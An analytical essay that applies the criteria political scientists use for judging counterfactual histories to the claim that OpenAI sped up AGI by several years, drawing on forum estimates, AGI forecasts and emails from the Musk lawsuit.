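# Plausibility criteria for counterfactual histories of AI development

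## What these claims assert and where the criteria come from

People who worry about the risks of AI often say that without OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, AGI would be years further off. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary a good deal. The claim is usually meant as a criticism. OpenAI's founders presented their lab in 2015 as a way to make advanced AI go well for humanity, but critics say it set off a race that left everyone less time to prepare.

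A backfire verdict is the judgement that an action meant to reduce AI risk left that risk higher than it would otherwise have been. The critic is comparing the real history, in which somebody took the action, with one in which nobody did. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the second history.

Verdicts on other technologies have the same structure. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) uses nuclear weapons as an example. People who think the bomb did good during the Cold War imagine that the superpowers would have gone to war without it, while some of their opponents imagine that the Cold War would have been milder or ended sooner. The verdict can depend entirely on which alternative is imagined. The Allied victory of 1918 looks good compared with German domination of Europe but disastrous compared with a Europe without Hitler, and Lebow thought that a German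 victory would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust.

### The parts of the claim

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if some past event or condition had been different. Its antecedent is the change to the past that the speaker supposes, and its consequent is the outcome the speaker says would follow. In the OpenAI claim, the antecedent is that nobody founds OpenAI, and the consequent is that AGI arrives years later (one published estimate is three to seven years).

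At least one connecting principle, an assumption or generalisation, links the antecedent to the consequent. People who make the OpenAI claim often leave this part out. They may be assuming that no other laboratory would have spent so heavily, so early, on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions or write code. Or they may be assuming that the success of ChatGPT drew money and talent into the whole field. Either assumption could be true even if the other is false.

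Critics make similar claims about Anthropic, a rival company, and about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique in which people compare a model's answers and developers then train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. All of these claims draw on the same few dates:

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
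- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announce OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory.
- **June 2017:** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later large language models.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2, and holds back the full version until November over worries about misuse.
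- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that it had trained with RLHF.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.

Two of these entries give some reason to doubt that AGI would be years further off without OpenAI. DeepMind was at work five years before OpenAI existed, and Google developed the transformer. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain why Google and DeepMind would have moved more slowly without OpenAI.

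### The objection that this is a parlour game

Many historians reject counterfactual history. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called it "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history", and E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, dismissed it as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarises Carr's three objections. Such histories are arbitrary because the historian picks one turning point and ignores the others, speculative because imagination has to supply everything that follows, and self-serving because historians tend to build the ones that suit what they already believe.

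These objections all apply to the OpenAI claim. There is no obvious reason to start in December 2015 rather than January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, and nobody can trace a decade of research that never took place. People's opinions of OpenAI also affect which alternatives they find easy to imagine. Someone who dislikes the company can easily picture a slower, calmer world without it, while an employee can just as easily picture Google reaching the same point just as soon.

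Some evidence also supports the charge that judgments about counterfactuals are self-serving. Lebow reports a survey of international relations specialists in which those most attached to general theories were also the most dismissive of counterfactuals that start from a small, realistic change. When such a change did alter the course of history, they were the most likely to think of a later event that would restore it. Levy observes that scholars who stress chance and scholars who stress deep structural causes often study the same historical case and reach opposite conclusions about what would have happened.

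The usual reply is that nobody can talk about causes without counterfactuals. Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) gives the most careful version. According to Fearon, a researcher who thinks that C caused E and cannot run an experiment has only two options. The researcher can imagine a case without C and ask whether E would still have happened, or find other real cases, some with C and some without, and check whether E tends to occur when C does.

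He explains the need for a second case by counting degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. One case and one suspected cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A researcher can't draw a causal conclusion from negative degrees of freedom, so they have to add cases, real or imagined. We can observe only one AI industry, and it includes OpenAI, so anyone who wants to know what difference OpenAI made has to rely largely on imagined cases.

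Large samples don't remove the problem either. Fearon shows that a statistician who interprets a regression causally has to accept the counterfactual that if the cases in the sample had had different values on the suspected cause, the other influences on the outcome would not have differed systematically. Random assignment guarantees this in an experiment, but in other studies the statistician has to assume it.

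Carr used counterfactual reasoning himself, despite dismissing it as a parlour game. Lebow points out that when Carr described Stalin as having hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, he implied that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Carr never had to defend this ambitious counterfactual because he didn't state it.

Unstated counterfactuals of this kind can do damage. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy administration officials and many scholars maintained that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer with him beforehand. Lebow says that no evidence supported this claim, yet it became conventional wisdom and helped shape later policy, including the American intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years indicated instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret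 because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. A belief that some past attempt at AI safety backfired could influence decisions in a similar way, for instance by persuading people that founding a careful laboratory can only intensify the race.

The reply shows that anyone who blames OpenAI for bringing AGI closer is already relying on an alternative history, even if they haven't written it down, but it doesn't show that anyone can know what happens in that history. Fearon gave no firm answer on whether counterfactual argument is a viable way to test causal hypotheses. He asked only that researchers who use it make their counterfactuals as explicit and defensible as they can. Doing so addresses part of Carr's complaint, because readers can attack an alternative history once it is written down.

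### An exception for sufficient causes

Levy allows that one kind of causal statement, that x was sufficient for y, implies nothing in particular about what would have happened without x. Some other factor z might also have been enough to bring y about. The statement does imply that if y had not happened, x could not have happened either, but that counterfactual changes the outcome, so it does not show what removing the cause would do.

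This matters for arguments about backfire. "OpenAI started the race" often means only that a laboratory with OpenAI's money and ambitions was enough to start one. That could be true even if Google or another company would have started a race a year later. A critic who concludes that "without OpenAI there would have been no race" needs the much stronger claim that OpenAI was necessary. Levy considers counterfactual analysis the only way to assess claims of necessity within a single case.

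However, he adds that removing one sufficient cause closes one route to the outcome, and so presumably makes the outcome less likely. This helps the critic a little, but the critic still can't tell how much less likely a race becomes, and a verdict of backfire depends on that amount.

### From Weber to Levy

People who use alternative histories need some way to tell better ones from worse. The sociologist Max Weber began to address this in a 1905 essay. "In order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones", he wrote, and he wanted these to depart from the record as little as possible. According to Lebow, Weber's reason was that the more a historian changes the values, goals and circumstances of the people involved, the harder it becomes to predict what they would do.

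The philosopher Nelson Goodman contributed much of the vocabulary in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, including the terms "connecting principles" and "cotenability". Cotenability requires that the connecting principles be consistent with one another and still hold once the antecedent is supposed. Goodman also worked on projectability, the question of which generalisations people can rely on for cases they have not yet seen.

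In the early 1990s political scientists still had no agreed list of tests for counterfactuals. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a collection of essays to which Fearon and Lebow also contributed. Levy credits Tetlock and Belkin with being the first to turn the ordinary standards for judging theories into rules for counterfactuals. They meant the rules for uses ranging from case studies to game theory and statistics. Lebow responded four years later with a list of eight, and Levy revised the whole set in 2015.

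| Criterion | Tetlock and Belkin, 1996 | Lebow, 2000 | Levy, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: state the antecedent, the consequent and the link between them | Include it | Keeps it, and asks what else the antecedent would need | Keeps it, and asks whether the link is certain or only probable |
| Minimal rewrite: alter as few well-established facts as possible | Include it | Keeps it, but cares more about the kind of change than the number | Keeps it, for the antecedent only |
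| Cotenability: use connecting principles that fit with each other and with the antecedent | Include it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Enabling counterfactuals: check that the further changes which make the antecedent possible do not undercut it | – | Adds it | Merges it into cotenability |
| Theory: rely on well-established generalisations | Include it | Loosens it: name whatever theory or assumption the argument uses | Keeps it, and accepts generalisations that hold only under certain conditions |
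| Statistics: respect well-established statistical regularities | Include it | Drops it | Merges it into theory, and accepts other kinds of evidence |
| Projectability: test the connecting principles on cases that people can observe | Include it | Drops it | Merges it into theory |
| Compound probability: remember that every further step makes the outcome less likely | – | Adds it, from later work by Tetlock | Covers it under clarity and temporal proximity |
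| Interconnected causes: ask what else the change would alter | – | Adds it | Covers it under minimal rewrite and cotenability |
| Redirecting counterfactuals: look for later events that bring history back to its course | – | Adds it, as "second-order counterfactuals" | Keeps it, and renames it |
| Historical accuracy: get the conditions at the point of divergence right | – | – | Adds it |
| Temporal proximity: prefer short spans and short causal chains | – | Covers it under compound probability | Adds it as a separate test |
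| Rival histories: compare the counterfactual with its competitors | – | Touches on it under second-order counterfactuals | Adds it as a separate test |

The largest disagreement concerns theory and evidence. Lebow dropped the two tests that tie a counterfactual most closely to data, and weakened the test of consistency with theory, because he thought fifty years of research had given political science no established laws. He also distrusted the data. He and Janice Gross Stein had reviewed the cases scholars used to test theories of military deterrence, and found that ideology had guided which cases the scholars counted and which they scored as Western successes. He expected his criteria to weed out poor counterfactuals but did not think they could validate good ones.

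Levy is more hopeful. He grants that international relations has few laws, but replies that without theory nothing limits what a person may imagine, which would prove Carr right. He therefore restores statistical consistency and projectability as parts of what makes a generalisation well established. He also takes up a suggestion from Fearon's chapter in the 1996 volume that the consequences in a counterfactual should stay close in time to the change it supposes. Lebow had called that rule extraordinarily restrictive, and Levy softens it by allowing long causal chains if the analyst admits how much less certain the later steps are.

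His side of the argument looks stronger for the OpenAI claim, because the claim is about a delay in years, and a critic cannot estimate that number without a theory of what drives AI progress. But AI forecasting has hardly more established laws than international relations, and Lebow's doubts about data that partisans have collected apply there too.

Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, reviews the original six criteria and suggests a different use for them. Tetlock and Belkin had found it disturbing that each school of thought might keep its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki accepts this, and would like scholars to map the possible histories that each theory allows and to keep several maps at once. That may be enough for a historian, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to call the founding of OpenAI a mistake. If AGI would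 arrive ten years later without OpenAI under one theory of AI progress, but only six months later under another, somebody has to judge which theory is better supported to reach a verdict.

### Plausible worlds and miracles

These lists apply to plausible-world counterfactuals, which start from a change that a reader can easily imagine having happened, such as an assassin missing or a close election going the other way. Lebow also requires that the change have a real probability of leading to the outcome in question.

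Someone who proposes a miracle counterfactual need not explain how the alternative world could have grown out of the real one, because the purpose is to explore a theory or expose an assumption. One example from the literature is the claim that if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. The claim is meant to make people wonder whether NATO's delay had something to do with who the victims were.

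A more serious example is the political scientist John Mueller's argument that the superpowers would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Lebow calls this a miracle counterfactual because removing the bomb from history would mean rewriting a century of science and politics. He adds that a plausible change might well have led people to develop the bomb earlier or later.

The same distinction applies to claims about AI. "If nobody had ever discovered deep learning" and "if every AI company had cared only about safety" both belong with Mueller's world. The second can help someone think about how much of the danger comes from competition and how much from the technology, but it is no basis for blaming the people who founded a particular laboratory in 2015. The OpenAI claim is about timing, and it is at least a candidate for plausibility because its antecedent requires only that a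 handful of people had decided differently one winter.

A small change to history may still lead to much the same outcome. A few different ballots in Florida in 2000 would have made Al Gore president, and many people assume that he would have kept the United States out of Iraq. Frank Harvey, whose book-length study Levy holds up as a model of the method, examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the pressures on him, and concluded that he would probably have gone to war as well. Similarly, it might have taken little to prevent OpenAI from being founded, and AGI could still arrive at nearly the same time without it.

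## Stating the antecedent and the outcome precisely

Harvey's question about Gore and Iraq had a clear antecedent and a clear outcome. People who say that AGI would be years further off without OpenAI seldom specify either. "Without OpenAI" could mean that nobody founded the company or that it later made different decisions, and people use "AGI" to mean several things.

Levy's test of clarity also covers the link between the antecedent and the outcome. The analyst should say whether that link is certain or only probable, and should list the alternatives if several paths lead to the same outcome or one change could lead to several. A critic of OpenAI, for instance, would have to say whether the delay comes from less spending by other laboratories, less outside investment, or both.

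Levy's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo in June 1914. People often say that the First World War would not have happened if he had lived, but he could have lived in at least four ways. His assassin, Gavrilo Princip, could have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, Sophie, or held his fire after the first bomb went off that day. Or nobody could have made an attempt at all. Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case. It would have had far more reason to punish Serbia if Sophie had been killed than if it had never heard of a plot. "No war" is just as unclear, because it could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or over the next several years.

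A vague claim is hard to test because the speaker can always switch to another version of it. If someone points out that Google had its own language models, the speaker can reply that they meant the investment boom. But more detail doesn't always help, since each added detail makes the claim less likely to be true. Suppose a critic claims that without OpenAI the first popular chatbot would have come from Google, in 2027, with AGI following in 2040. If each of those three details has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole claim has a 12.5 per cent chance. Levy concludes that the most useful counterfactuals are moderately specific.

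### What the estimate of three to seven years measures

The most explicit published estimate of OpenAI's effect is in a comment on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch posted on the online forum LessWrong on 24 May 2023. Critch argued that people were vilifying OpenAI too much. One commenter replied that OpenAI was better than most companies that might have taken its place, but not by enough to make up for "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline".

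The commenter explains the figure as a guess at how much later someone would have developed "ChatGPT-like capabilities" if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and had not decided to invest in RLHF. OpenAI still exists in this alternative history, and the outcome is the date of a certain kind of language model, not the arrival of AGI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the estimate puts its equivalent somewhere between late 2025 and late 2029.

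The commenter also gave a connecting principle, that few organisations were in a position to try either bet and even fewer would have tried soon. They called the figure "just my eyeballing" and "not a very confident number", and asked for better-informed estimates. They did not say how likely the true delay was to fall inside the range, so readers can't tell how much a one-year delay would have surprised them.

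They chose ChatGPT as the marker because they saw it as the main moment when the world realized what AI could do. In their view, building larger language models had been an interesting bet that few people cared about, but became an obvious thing to try after ChatGPT. They found it implausible that a model as impressive as GPT-4 would take more than three years to follow a ChatGPT-like system. GPT-4 actually followed ChatGPT in less than four months.

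That argument extends only to GPT-4, which is well short of AGI. To conclude that a later ChatGPT means a later AGI, a critic needs another connecting principle, that the time between the two is roughly fixed. A later reply in the thread suggests that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. If that is right, a five-year delay to ChatGPT means a five-year delay to AGI. But the delay to AGI would be shorter if the gap can shrink, for instance because computing power keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

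The commenter switches between these versions within a few lines. They ask how long the world would have taken to develop something like ChatGPT "without OpenAI", which is a larger change than OpenAI declining two bets. They also weigh OpenAI's benefits against "an extra 3 to 7 years of working on alignment" (research on making AI systems do what people intend), treating the delay to ChatGPT as a delay to AGI.

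Even in the narrow version, the commenter does not say what OpenAI does instead of scaling, or for how long. A company that decided against scaling in 2019 could have changed its mind in 2021. It is also unclear whether "ChatGPT-like capabilities" would include a model that was never released. The commenter notes that Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world at some point, and that Google did not release it as a product. The date when these capabilities arrive depends on research, and if the public has to be able to use the model, it also depends on a company being willing to risk releasing it.

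### Four antecedents and three outcomes

OpenAI's history has at least four points where a counterfactual could change it, and people who discuss its influence care about at least three outcomes. The sentence "without OpenAI, things would have gone more slowly" could therefore mean any of at least twelve different claims.

| Change to the past | Date of a ChatGPT-like product | Date of AGI | Number of serious competitors |
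|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds OpenAI (2015) | Depends on what Google and OpenAI's would-be founders do instead | Later, if DeepMind works on slowly and quietly | Fewer at first, and former OpenAI staff cannot found Anthropic |
| OpenAI never bets on scale (2019–20) | 3 to 7 years later, on the LessWrong commenter's estimate, which also removes the investment in RLHF | 3 to 7 years later, but only if the gap between ChatGPT and AGI is fixed | OpenAI remains, but its rivals have no GPT-3 to imitate |
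| OpenAI builds GPT-3 but does not publicise it (2020) | Perhaps no later, because OpenAI can still build on GPT-3 | Later, if other laboratories needed the paper to see the value of scale | Fewer, if the paper drew other laboratories in |
| OpenAI does not release ChatGPT (2022) | About six months later, if Google and others were that close | Later, if the money that followed ChatGPT sped up research | Fewer, if ChatGPT attracted investors who would otherwise have stayed away |

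Another participant in the thread guesses that Google and other companies were "only ~6 months away" from releases of their own. This estimate and the estimate of three to seven years could both be correct, because they apply to different counterfactuals. The six months apply to a world in which GPT-3 has been public for more than two years and Google has already built PaLM, while the three to seven years apply to a world in which OpenAI never builds GPT-3. A defender of OpenAI therefore can't use the shorter estimate to show that the bet on scale made no difference, nor can a critic use the longer one to condemn the release of ChatGPT.

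The commenter who gave the longer estimate also put the chance of a Google competitor to ChatGPT at 50 per cent before 2024 and 90 per cent before 2025. This forecast is about a Google that had just watched ChatGPT succeed, so it isn't evidence that Google would soon have built a chatbot without ChatGPT's example. The forecast also depends on what counts as a competitor. Google had opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, two months before Critch's post, so the commenter presumably had a stricter definition in mind.

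Some of the best evidence about publicity concerns the GPT-3 paper. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was running AI at Tesla when the paper came out, describes its effect on him in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Karpathy recalls that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. After the GPT-3 paper he would have known exactly what to do, because it convinced him that a bigger model of the same kind would simply get better at many practical tasks. This is one researcher's recollection, but it suggests that people outside OpenAI learned something from the paper that they had not already worked out. It is relevant to a history in which OpenAI builds GPT-3 and keeps quiet about it. It isn't evidence of what difference the release of ChatGPT made two and a half years later, because the paper's lesson was already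 public.

"OpenAI does not release ChatGPT" also needs more detail. Another participant in the thread points out that OpenAI had already given the public access to two closely related models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, although ordinary people had no easy way to use them. Safety researchers were studying these models before ChatGPT came out. So a critic has to say whether OpenAI withholds only the chatbot or the underlying models as well. If it withholds only the chatbot, researchers lose little and the main change is in public attention.

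That change could still be large. Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but according to OpenAI's president, ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. The company had underestimated demand, but we can't tell from these figures whether the excitement depended on OpenAI acting when it did. One participant in the LessWrong thread blames ChatGPT for a wave of venture capital that went mostly into making AI more capable, while another thinks hype and funding were bound to come once AI research reached a certain point.

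Evidence about competitors from one row of the table is especially hard to apply to another, because a release can discourage rivals as well as attract them. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability, a rival company, or someone else did. He wrote that such a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (email from *Musk v. Altman*, reproduced in Willison 2026). This was an interested party's prediction about a model given away to run at home, and it doesn't show what happened. But it does mean we can't assume that every OpenAI release added to the number of competitors.

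Counting competitors also requires deciding which ones are serious. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes an "unfathomable number" of companies working on AI, but says that two, OpenAI and Anthropic, are setting the pace. Removing OpenAI hardly changes the total if every company counts, but if only the leaders count, it eliminates one of the two and puts the other in doubt, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

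One commenter imagines that if nobody had founded OpenAI, "perhaps" DeepMind "plugs along quietly and slowly towards AGI" and fully understands the danger before there is much public or commercial excitement. The commenter doesn't estimate the delay. The estimate of three to seven years, which people sometimes borrow for this world, assumes that OpenAI exists. Without OpenAI, the delay could be longer, because nobody there could return to scaling later, or shorter, if the people who would have joined the company had pursued the same ideas at Google.

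Critch's post contains a similar ambiguity in a claim that favours OpenAI. He credits the company's public testimony with helping people face the risks of AI, both compared with a more secretive OpenAI and "relative to OpenAI not existing at all". These are separate claims. Frank testimony to Congress is clearly better for public understanding than silence from the same company. Whether the public is better prepared than it would have been without OpenAI depends on how much less there would have been to testify about.

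### An outcome that nobody has observed

When historians argue about what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had lived, they know that war broke out in the summer of 1914, so they have to imagine only the alternative. The same is true of counterfactual claims about when ChatGPT would have been released, because its actual release date is on record. But people disagree about what AGI is, and there is no agreed date for its arrival, so a counterfactual claim about when it would arrive compares a forecast for an imaginary history with a forecast for the real one.

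The choice of definition can move a forecast by as much as the delay in dispute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* guesses that she would have said about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and then run the economy by itself. The six-year difference, though a guess, comes entirely from the definition and is near the top of the three-to-seven-year range.

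Forecasts from 2026 are further apart. In July, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047. The earliest and latest of these dates are more than twenty years apart, about three times the longest delay in the LessWrong estimate. The gap comes partly from the different definitions and partly from the different groups of forecasters.

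It doesn't follow that nobody can estimate the delay. A passenger who has no idea when a train will arrive can still know that an extra ten-minute stop will make it ten minutes later, provided the driver doesn't make up the time. If R is the date of AGI in the real history and A is the date in the alternative one, the delay is A − R, and the uncertainty about it is

Var(A − R) = Var(A) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(A, R).

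Var (variance) measures how spread out the possible values are, and Cov (covariance) measures how much the two dates vary together. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is ten years for each date. If the dates are unrelated, the standard deviation of the delay is about fourteen years, and an estimate of three to seven years means very little. If the correlation between them is 0.95, because whatever makes AGI hard makes it equally hard in both histories, the standard deviation of the delay falls to about three years.

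A critic can be much surer of the delay than of either date, but only with a theory that explains why the two dates move together. The critic also has to use the same definition of AGI for both dates, or some of the apparent delay will come from the change of definition.

People can agree on a precise definition of an outcome when something depends on it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The bet has a clear event and a fixed date, so nobody will need to argue about whether the outcome has occurred.

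A similarly definite version of the OpenAI claim might be that if OpenAI had decided in 2019 not to build GPT-3 or invest in RLHF, and had kept to that decision, the public would probably not have had a chatbot as capable as ChatGPT before November 2025. This claim could well be false, but its antecedent, outcome and degree of confidence are clear enough to dispute. A critic who wants to replace the chatbot with AGI has to define AGI and explain why the delay would last that long.

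## Changing as little of the past as possible

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a counterfactual's antecedent should alter as few well-established facts as possible. The rule is meant to prevent a critic from basing an alternative history on a precisely described action that OpenAI would never have taken.

Changing little of the past serves the same purpose as using a control group in medicine. When researchers give a drug to one group of patients, withhold it from another and keep everything else the same, they can attribute a difference in recovery to the drug. Levy sees a counterfactual as a similar comparison between a real case and an imagined one. If the imagined history differs from ours only because OpenAI is missing, a later date for AGI must come from OpenAI's absence. If Google also never buys DeepMind and computer chips cost twice as much, nobody can tell which of the three changes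 caused the delay.

Any change to history brings others with it. Levy quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin's remark that "we can never do merely one thing" and treats the single isolated change as an ideal that analysts can only approach. He applies the rule of changing as little as possible only to the antecedent. The consequences can be as large as the argument supports, since the analyst is trying to find out how large they are.

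Levy adds the corollary that the best antecedents were likely beforehand and the real events they replace were unlikely. Franz Ferdinand's survival is a good antecedent because the plot against him was more likely to fail than succeed. Levy's other main example is the close US presidential election of 2000. Putting Gore in Bush's place changes the president's beliefs, personality and advisers, but leaves the political system, the economy and public attitudes as they were.

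The claim that the Cold War would not have happened if the Soviet Union had been a democracy requires changing too much of the past. Anything that could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy.

### Which alternatives were open

The turning points in OpenAI's history were mostly deliberate choices by a few people, so chance events like the Florida count are of limited help. The analyst needs to know which other choices those people could realistically have made.

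The historian Niall Ferguson would allow only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. This keeps historians from inventing options with hindsight, but Lebow thinks it excludes far too much. It would rule out a history in which the archduke's driver stayed on the planned route, because nobody had put that option in writing. It would also rule out changes in illness, weather and impulsive decisions, and favour people who felt safe enough to keep records. Lebow adds that Ferguson broke his own rule by arguing that a larger German army might have averted the First World War, since the German chancellor had never seriously considered the plan for one.

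The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen are stricter, accepting only options that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated". The historian Paul Schroeder was more permissive. He wanted historians to include possibilities that people at the time overlooked or didn't take seriously, as long as they could have acted on them in the circumstances.

Levy is also willing to consider neglected options, but he wants to know why people neglected them. Changing the decision is a small change if a message went astray in a normally well-run organisation, or if an erratic leader ignored the option for no clear reason. It is a large change if the leaders thought that they lacked the resources, that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits or that the public would punish them. The analyst would then have to remove those reasons as well as reverse the decision.

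Levy makes the same point with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. A choice that a player would never make, given how the others would respond, is not a small change. But many games have more than one stable outcome. Suppose two laboratories would each race if the other raced and hold back if the other held back. Both outcomes are then stable, so a history in which they hold back could count as a minimal rewrite even though they actually raced.

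### What the lawsuit reveals about OpenAI's options

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's early choices comes from Musk's lawsuit against the company, which also produced Altman's email about Stability. During the case, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from 2015 onwards to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. These are good evidence of which options people discussed, but weaker evidence of why an option failed, because OpenAI selected the messages while it was a party to the dispute.

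The trial did not settle whose account was right, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and never weighed the merits of the case. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for about 90 minutes. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

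An option can appear in the exhibits even if it never came close to happening. Gold and Delouya mention texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed a possible joint bid for OpenAI. These texts would satisfy Ferguson, but Capoccia and Kelemen would want evidence that a sale nearly went through.

### The founding and the first donations

The running claim depends most on the decision to found OpenAI at all. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the public announcement, Altman sent Musk a plan for a non-profit whose board would include the two of them and Sutskever. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. Neither man proposed dropping the project, so these emails support a counterfactual in which OpenAI is organised differently.

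The founders also had a strong motive to go ahead. In February 2016 Musk emailed his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever reminded him of his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", which they said they shared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a similar account of the founding in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. The emails are stronger evidence, because his account is second-hand and comes a decade later.

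"Nobody founds OpenAI" is therefore a bigger change than it looks. Only a handful of people would have had to decide differently, but under Levy's test the critic also has to explain what happened to their fear of Google. If they were still afraid, they might well have started something similar a year later.

A history in which OpenAI is founded and then fades is easier to defend. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalls "15 nerds" trying to work out how to make progress, and says the company succeeded "against all reasonable odds". Successful founders have a reason to exaggerate the odds against them, but Musk was just as gloomy before anyone knew the outcome. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at 0 per cent, "Not 1%", without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He had left OpenAI by then and was hardly neutral either. Still, if even half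 of this pessimism was justified, early failure was likely beforehand, which is the kind of change Levy's corollary recommends.

OpenAI could most obviously have failed for lack of money. Musk gave it $38 million in the early years, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, granted it another $30 million over three years. It's easy to imagine Open Philanthropy turning down just this one grant, though it isn't clear that anyone there argued for doing so. It's harder to work out what would have happened next.

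The $30 million grant was significant at the time. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated that over the next year this would cost no more than $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for running it, which together is less than the grant. But he also thought that AGI might require nearly $10 billion of hardware, and the grant was only 0.3 per cent of that.

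People who think the grant mattered sometimes treat research as a lottery in which more money buys more tickets. Suppose each $1 million experiment has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a result that attracts a huge investment. If the $30 million grant is all the money a laboratory has, the laboratory has a 26 per cent chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). If it already has $100 million, the grant raises its chance from about 63 to 73 per cent. If it already has $500 million, the grant adds less than one percentage point.

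OpenAI probably had other ways to raise the money. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In December Altman wrote that the company had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have looked for investors sooner. It might then have had less to show them, but it probably would not have had to close.

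### The break with Musk

The best-documented near miss came in September 2017. That summer, OpenAI's leaders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they agreed with Musk to create a for-profit company. On 11 August, after an OpenAI program beat the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, Musk called the victory "the triggering event".

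Musk wanted to be chief executive, with more than half the shares and initial control of the board. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. On the 19th, while considering their "final commitment", Brockman and Sutskever decided they had made a mistake. The next afternoon they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, and that the for-profit plan was no longer an option.

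This alternative passes even Capoccia and Kelemen's test. Musk favoured it, Brockman and Sutskever almost accepted it, and by their own account Altman was the one who "stood his ground". OpenAI acknowledges that it came close to agreeing.

The options in early 2018, just before Musk announced his departure in February, were weaker. By OpenAI's account, he proposed moving the laboratory into Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but the staff did not want to work there, which is the kind of strong reason that Levy's test excludes. OpenAI had also looked into selling a cryptocurrency to the public. Musk refused to support this because he expected a "massive loss of credibility", and Brockman replied that his own thinking had moved the same way.

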